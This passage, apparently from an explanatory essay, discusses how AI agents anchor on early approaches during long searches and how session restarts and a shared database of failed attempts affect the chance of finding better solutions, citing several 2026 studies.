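A long search also has a drawback that independent attempts avoid. A model whose context is full of one approach becomes more likely to propose it again. This anchoring resembles the way designers stick to their own first idea. In Smith's full procedure, the correlation between a run's first score and its best score was 0.89, so a run that started badly seldom recovered.

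Agents behave similarly on other long tasks. *OdysseyArena* (2026), which tests whether agents can work out hidden rules, examined 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 38 of them, the agent settled early on a poor strategy without testing alternatives systematically. The context may have caused this, but a model can also settle early because it has a strong default answer.

Restarting an agent clears its context. Suppose an agent proposes the better solution to the slow web page in 1% of fresh attempts, but only 0.2% (an invented figure) when its context already contains a caching attempt. If it starts with caching, as it usually does, and makes 20 attempts in one session, its chance of finding the better solution is about 4%. With 20 fresh sessions of one attempt each, the chance is 18%.

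Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that after more than five programs without progress, a restart raised both the chance of an improvement and its average size. In one run, every improvement came right after a restart. But the agents mostly chose when to restart, so the stalls that ended in a restart may have differed from the others. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) also reports that methods for managing an agent's context can get agents to explore further when a web search stalls.

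A restart alone also erases the knowledge of what has failed, so the new agent will probably propose caching again. AgentDiscover's database is meant to prevent this. If it shows that caching has stopped yielding improvements, the new agent may treat caching as forbidden, the kind of constraint that raised the chance of success to 64% in the original example. But the database can also anchor the new agent. An agent that begins by reading the best program so far is much like the design students who saw an example picture. Farahbakhsh and colleagues did not test how much a new session should read.
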